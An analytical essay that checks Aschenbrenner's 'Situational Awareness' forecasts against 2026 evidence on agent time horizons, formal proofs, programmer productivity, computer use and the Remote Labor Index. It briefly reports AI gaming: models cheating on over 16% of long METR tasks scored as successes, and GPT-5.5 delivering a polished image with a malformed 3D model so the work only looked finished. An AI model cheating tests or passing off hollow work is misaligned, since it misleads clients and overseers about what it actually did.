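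A rough calculation can compare these results with the projects of several weeks in Aschenbrenner's forecast. The spring horizons of 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80% imply a β of about 0.67. If the curve is equally steep for a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50%, that model would complete a three-week (120-hour) task about 32% of the time, and would reach 80% only on tasks of about five hours. At the current doubling time, the 50% horizon would reach three weeks around May 2027, and the 80% horizon would reach it in spring 2028. Aschenbrenner's deadline, the end of 2027, falls between those dates, so whether his forecast comes true may depend on how reliable a coworker has to be.

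The same curve bears on Kannegieter's argument that small errors would ruin long tasks. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each hour, a 50% success rate at 40 hours would mean 12.5% at 120 hours, well below the curve's 32%. The curve may be flatter because agents correct some of their mistakes, but tasks of equal length also differ in how well they suit a model, which would have the same effect. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

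The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers also threw out at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes, because the models had cheated.

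The larger difficulty is that most of METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs do not. The human completion times also come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than established employees. For the November update, METR included some tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

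### What millions of tokens buy

Aschenbrenner's table equates millions of tokens with several months of human work. Agents now produce far more than that. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and Claude rewrote the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

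*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents working under one researcher produced about 6 billion tokens on a mathematical formalisation. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 240,000 tokens a week, that is 25,000 weeks of human work, or about 480 years. Each intermediate theorem took about 200,000 tokens on average, a little under a working week. Nobody knows how long people would have needed, but a community of mathematicians had been working on the same formalisation since 2024 without completing it. The agents therefore did a very large amount of real work, whatever the exact conversion rate between tokens and human hours.

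More tokens alone were not enough, however, and scaffolding mattered a great deal. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each unproved statement to the smaller statements it depends on and shows which are ready to work on.

Two months later, Anthropic gave 1,000 agents, running an early version of Fable 5.2, a shared database and ordinary programming tools. They did not have Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. They proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with a third as many tokens as before. Each agent used about 2 million tokens, which Aschenbrenner's table equates to eight weeks of human work. People still supplied 60 statements to prove, the definitions in them, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 lemmas (minor results) from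 the September proof.

Formal proof suits this way of working unusually well. Lean rejects every invalid step, so later work cannot rest on an undetected error, and a large proof divides into thousands of pieces. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The Fermat proof is harder than that because its pieces depend on one another and someone has to choose them well. But it is weak evidence that a single agent could spend two months on a problem where each discovery changes the plan and nothing checks the intermediate steps.

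### More code, but not much more software

Measurements of programmers at work have been much less favourable to the forecast. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Most of them used an AI code editor with Claude models from before the spread of coding agents, so the trial provides little evidence about the tools of 2026.

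In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant. The missing tasks probably make both estimates of time saved too low, though METR could not say by how much.

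A newer METR design avoids the problem by giving every participant AI and varying the model. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more, at least on a task with a clear numerical score.

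Programmers who write code faster do not necessarily finish more software. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's October report on a study of more than 700 software firms. After a firm introduced coding agents, its programmers produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the rate at which they completed planned features and fixes did not change significantly. Human review offset the gain, as the time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49% and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often.

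*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. IT Brew reports that agents working alongside a programmer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by only 20%. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic model with that elasticity and equal weight on both, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% (2^(1/3) − 1) if human effort stayed the same.

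These studies are evidence against the idea that agents have already replaced programmers. They are weaker evidence about what agents can do, because firms take time to reorganise and most of the data predate the strongest models. Aschenbrenner expected such a delay with intermediate systems but not with the true remote worker, and an agent does not yet meet that description if a human must review every change it makes.

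### How close to an AI researcher or engineer?

Anthropic has published the strongest evidence in Aschenbrenner's favour. In its October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. The figure doesn't measure who chose what to build, and the GitHub data show that code volume can grow much faster than finished work. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, who said that writing code rarely slows the team down any more, but verification, code review and security do.

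Anthropic's other estimate comes closer to the forecast because it measures how much work Claude led, rather than how much it wrote. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But Claude worked under human supervision, people led the rest, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

METR provides a partial outside check. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate at 1.9 times and the range under other methods at 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration.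 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

A doubling is a large effect for a tool, but it is much smaller than the tenfold speed-up Aschenbrenner thought possible once models could do the whole job. He argued that a company could then run millions of copies and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. Even then, shortages of computing power for experiments might keep the speed-up well below tenfold, so a doubling does not prove that the models cannot do the whole job, though it suggests that people still do some work the models cannot.

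In June, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5 probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. After testing Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) found it substantially better at tasks with checkable answers but still thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

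Aschenbrenner's claim that models could do "the work of an AI researcher/engineer" by 2027 has therefore come true for much of the programming, at least at one leading company. Models do not yet do the whole job of an engineer, who must also answer for what goes into the product, or of a researcher, who must also decide which questions are worth asking. His forecast runs to the end of 2027, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

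## The remote worker: memory, computer use and whole jobs

Most remote jobs have no equivalent of a programmer's test suite, and much of what an employee needs to know is not in any file. To take over such a job, an agent would therefore depend heavily on the other two ingredients of Aschenbrenner's forecast, onboarding and computer use.

### A long context is not a month on the job

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposed solving the onboarding problem with a very long context window. But at his own conversion rate of 240,000 tokens of thought a week, the million tokens that Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold in 2024 would cover only about a month of an employee's thinking. A year would take about 12 million, not counting anything the employee reads or hears.

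Models also use long contexts less reliably than short ones. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked about it in different words, so the model could not simply match the wording. GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions correctly with very short texts and 70% with texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window. *AI in 2025* (2025), the editorial of an annual review of AI safety research, dismisses companies' claims about effective windows of one or ten million tokens. Newer models have probably improved, but in 2026 Claude's first attempts at the Fermat proof still failed because the agents lost track of the project.

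Even a perfect context window would differ from experience, because the text in it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The model starts each session with the same skills and has to read its background again. Memory features work around this by saving notes. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, and coding agents read a file of standing instructions in each project. These features partly remove two of Aschenbrenner's five limits, the lack of long-term memory and the ignorance of the particular user, but notes preserve only what a person or the model has put into words.

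Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, made the best-known version of this objection in June 2025. After spending more than a hundred hours building small tools for his own production work, he concluded that big companies were not using language models to transform their work mainly because it is hard to get the models to do normal human labour, rather than because managers were stodgy. He argued that people are useful because they build up context, study their own failures and get better with practice, while the user of a model can only keep rewording the instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong.

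Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was also less sceptical than Patel. The saxophone comparison seems too strong for many office jobs, where a good style guide or a list of past mistakes teaches a newcomer most of what they need. It fits better where an employee's judgement is hard to write down.

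In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also argued that the labs' own behaviour suggested a model that learned like a person was not close. An industry had grown up to build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel, and Patel argued that this effort would be pointless if such a model were close. The inference is shaky, because a lab may want to sell a spreadsheet agent this year even if it expects a better learner in three years, and once it has trained a skill into one model, every copy has it.

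In November 2026 Patel shortened his forecast but did not change his diagnosis of current models. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he maintained that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 could solve famous open problems in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor".

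The two positions are consistent because Patel expects the automation of AI research to come first. Much of that research has measurable results, which suits current models, and he thinks automated researchers could then fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. On this view, Aschenbrenner's remote worker might arrive roughly on time, but by a route he did not stress in his discussion of onboarding. People or AI systems would have to invent a new way for models to learn, because models do not already have a latent ability that a longer context would unlock.

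### Using a computer

An agent operates a computer in a loop. The software around the model takes a screenshot, and the model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing a date. The software carries out the action and takes another screenshot. The model then checks whether the right menu opened or the form accepted the date, and chooses the next action. A task that takes a person two minutes can need dozens of these rounds, and a missed click or unexpected pop-up can make any of them fail.

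OSWorld, a benchmark that academic researchers released in April 2024, tests computer use on 369 tasks in real applications, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser's settings. The best model at the time completed 12% of them, and people completed 72%. Anthropic reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Both results come from a corrected version of the test, so they are only roughly comparable with the 2024 scores. The people tested were university students who had not used the particular software before, so 72% is a low standard for a colleague. Even so, models went from failing most short computer tasks to matching untrained people in about two years, and Aschenbrenner was right to expect rapid progress.

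Products followed more slowly. According to *AI in 2025*, coding and search agents arrived that year, but other agents had "not much" to show. In January 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who are not programmers. It works on files on the user's computer and connects directly to dozens of applications. Where no connection exists, it controls the mouse and keyboard. A later feature, Dispatch, lets the user send Cowork instructions by phone.

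One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* describes asking Cowork to check whether a graph in a presentation was out of date. Cowork opened the slides and searched the computer for newer data. After the user sent a link to a more recent paper, it cut out the new graph and put it in the slide. It got stuck once, when a website blocked a download. The reviewer found this very impressive but called the direct control of the computer "error-prone in practice".

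This is recognisably the agent Aschenbrenner described, although it still needs a person to assign it one task at a time. Its remaining weakness is operating the kind of software that professionals spend years learning. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tested agents on commissioned work in 2026 and named this as their weakest skill.

### Freelance projects judged as a client would

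Those commissions make up the Remote Labor Index, the closest thing to a direct test of the forecast outside software. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance jobs. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, worth over $140,000 and more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The fields include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index.

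An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people compare the agent's work with what the paid professional delivered, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. Scale Labs, the Scale AI group that runs the evaluations, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. The automation rate is the share of projects the evaluators accept.

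| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November scores are from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1% because US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects.

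The best score has doubled about every three months. Hinchcliffe warns against extending that trend, since one more doubling would take the score to 83% and another would take it past the maximum. Part of the rise came from better scaffolding. For the July tests, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would until the first agent had fixed it. These additions are unhobbling in Aschenbrenner's sense, but the model also matters a great deal, because the three models tested in July had similar setups and scored from 6.3% to 15.8%.

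The evaluators also caught work that only looked finished. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model that could not have produced it. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the humans. Evaluators had to open the 3D file in the right program to catch the bathroom mismatch, and the AI judge had the same trouble using such programs as the agents it was judging.

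An agent that fails most of the time can cost more than the work pays, though agents were getting cheaper per accepted project by the end of 2026. The average project paid about $600. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, so at a success rate of 15.8% each accepted project could cost as much as $950, not counting anyone's time to find the good ones. At 41.3%, the same budget would come to about $360 per accepted project.

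Surprisingly, success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as human working time increased, unlike on METR's software tasks. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which was quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. So a forecast that the METR horizon will reach three weeks in 2027 is little help in predicting when an agent could do three weeks of an architect's work.

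Even a score near 100% would leave part of Aschenbrenner's claim untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that tasks like these are too well defined and self-contained to show that a whole profession can be automated. Somebody has already written the brief and gathered the files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the brief should be.

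The test that most resembles hiring somebody comes from Epoch AI, which gave models its own staff's work, though the test is small and Epoch AI is an unusual organisation. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, for which the models had to gather context and use tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. A draft that earns 65% may still need a colleague to redo it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a later round with six models, including these two, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

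### The sonic boom

Aschenbrenner also thought it plausible that the remote worker would arrive before companies had finished adapting to earlier agents, causing the economic value of AI to jump. He called this a "sonic boom". Companies have to change their procedures and build new systems to get much out of an imperfect agent, but a true remote worker would need few such changes because it could join the company's chat and use the software already there.

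The figures for 2026 are consistent with a slow period before such a boom. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do over 60% of computing and publishing firms. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies report any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

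None of these figures measures what the models can do. A firm counts as a user even if its staff only polish emails with a chatbot, and a capable agent may go unused because the legal department has not approved it. Adoption would also be slow if Patel were right that it is hard to get useful labour from the models. One Useful Thing offers a third explanation, closer to Aschenbrenner's, which is that people are using capable models through chat windows poorly suited to serious work.

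The speed of adoption would distinguish these possibilities once an agent passes something like Epoch AI's employee test. Aschenbrenner will have been right if companies then put it to work within months, without reorganising, and output in those occupations rises sharply. The prediction fails if the economic gains grow steadily along with the models, or if companies take years to adopt even a fully capable agent because of security, liability or the need to check its work. Software already looks more like steady growth, since programmers adopted coding agents quickly despite their faults. The boom also depends on onboarding. If an agent cannot pick up unwritten knowledge, somebody has to write it down first, which is the integration work that a drop-in worker was supposed to avoid.

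### Grades and later forecasts

Two people posted scorecards of the whole essay on the EA Forum in 2026. Claude supplied most of the analysis in the March scorecard. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, from June, discloses that AI probably generated more than 30% of its text and that Claude helped substantially with the research. Both scorecards are useful as lists of evidence, but their agreement should not count as two independent human judgements.

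The June scorecard leaves AGI by 2027 open and rates the claim about outpacing college graduates as on track, citing a score of about 83% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of knowledge work. It would change the second grade to wrong if, by the end of 2026, models still cannot complete most representative entry-level tasks from start to finish without human cleanup. With under a month to go, the best score on the Remote Labor Index is 41%, and no model has met Epoch AI's standard. The on-track grade therefore looks generous, although whether the condition for changing it is met is arguable because neither test consists of entry-level work.

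Aschenbrenner has become more confident. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The Chinese journalist 晓静 (2026) summarises the argument in more detail in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. Aschenbrenner, whose fund's largest private holding is Anthropic, expects 2027 to bring as much progress as three years at 2024's pace. He thinks automated systems could replace AI researchers on a large scale by the end of 2027.

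In 晓静's summary, most of today's agents resemble a virtual intern who needs constant instructions and corrections from a person. That description fits Cowork, which falls well short of the coworker Aschenbrenner predicted for 2027. He now expects the next step to be something like a virtual department, rather than the one new employee he described in 2024. Hundreds of agents would work for days or weeks under agents that manage them. He grants that AI may let researchers write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because computing power is scarce. He expects this to slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

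Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also disagree about how much that constraint matters, as they discussed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI researchers, working with a fixed supply of computing power and data, could keep speeding up their own progress for long, and he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of training data will then disappear fairly quickly.

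Erdil expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating any game would be impressive, but how long the model took to learn one it had never seen would matter more for the remote worker. Patel lists speed of learning among the key differences between people and current AI.
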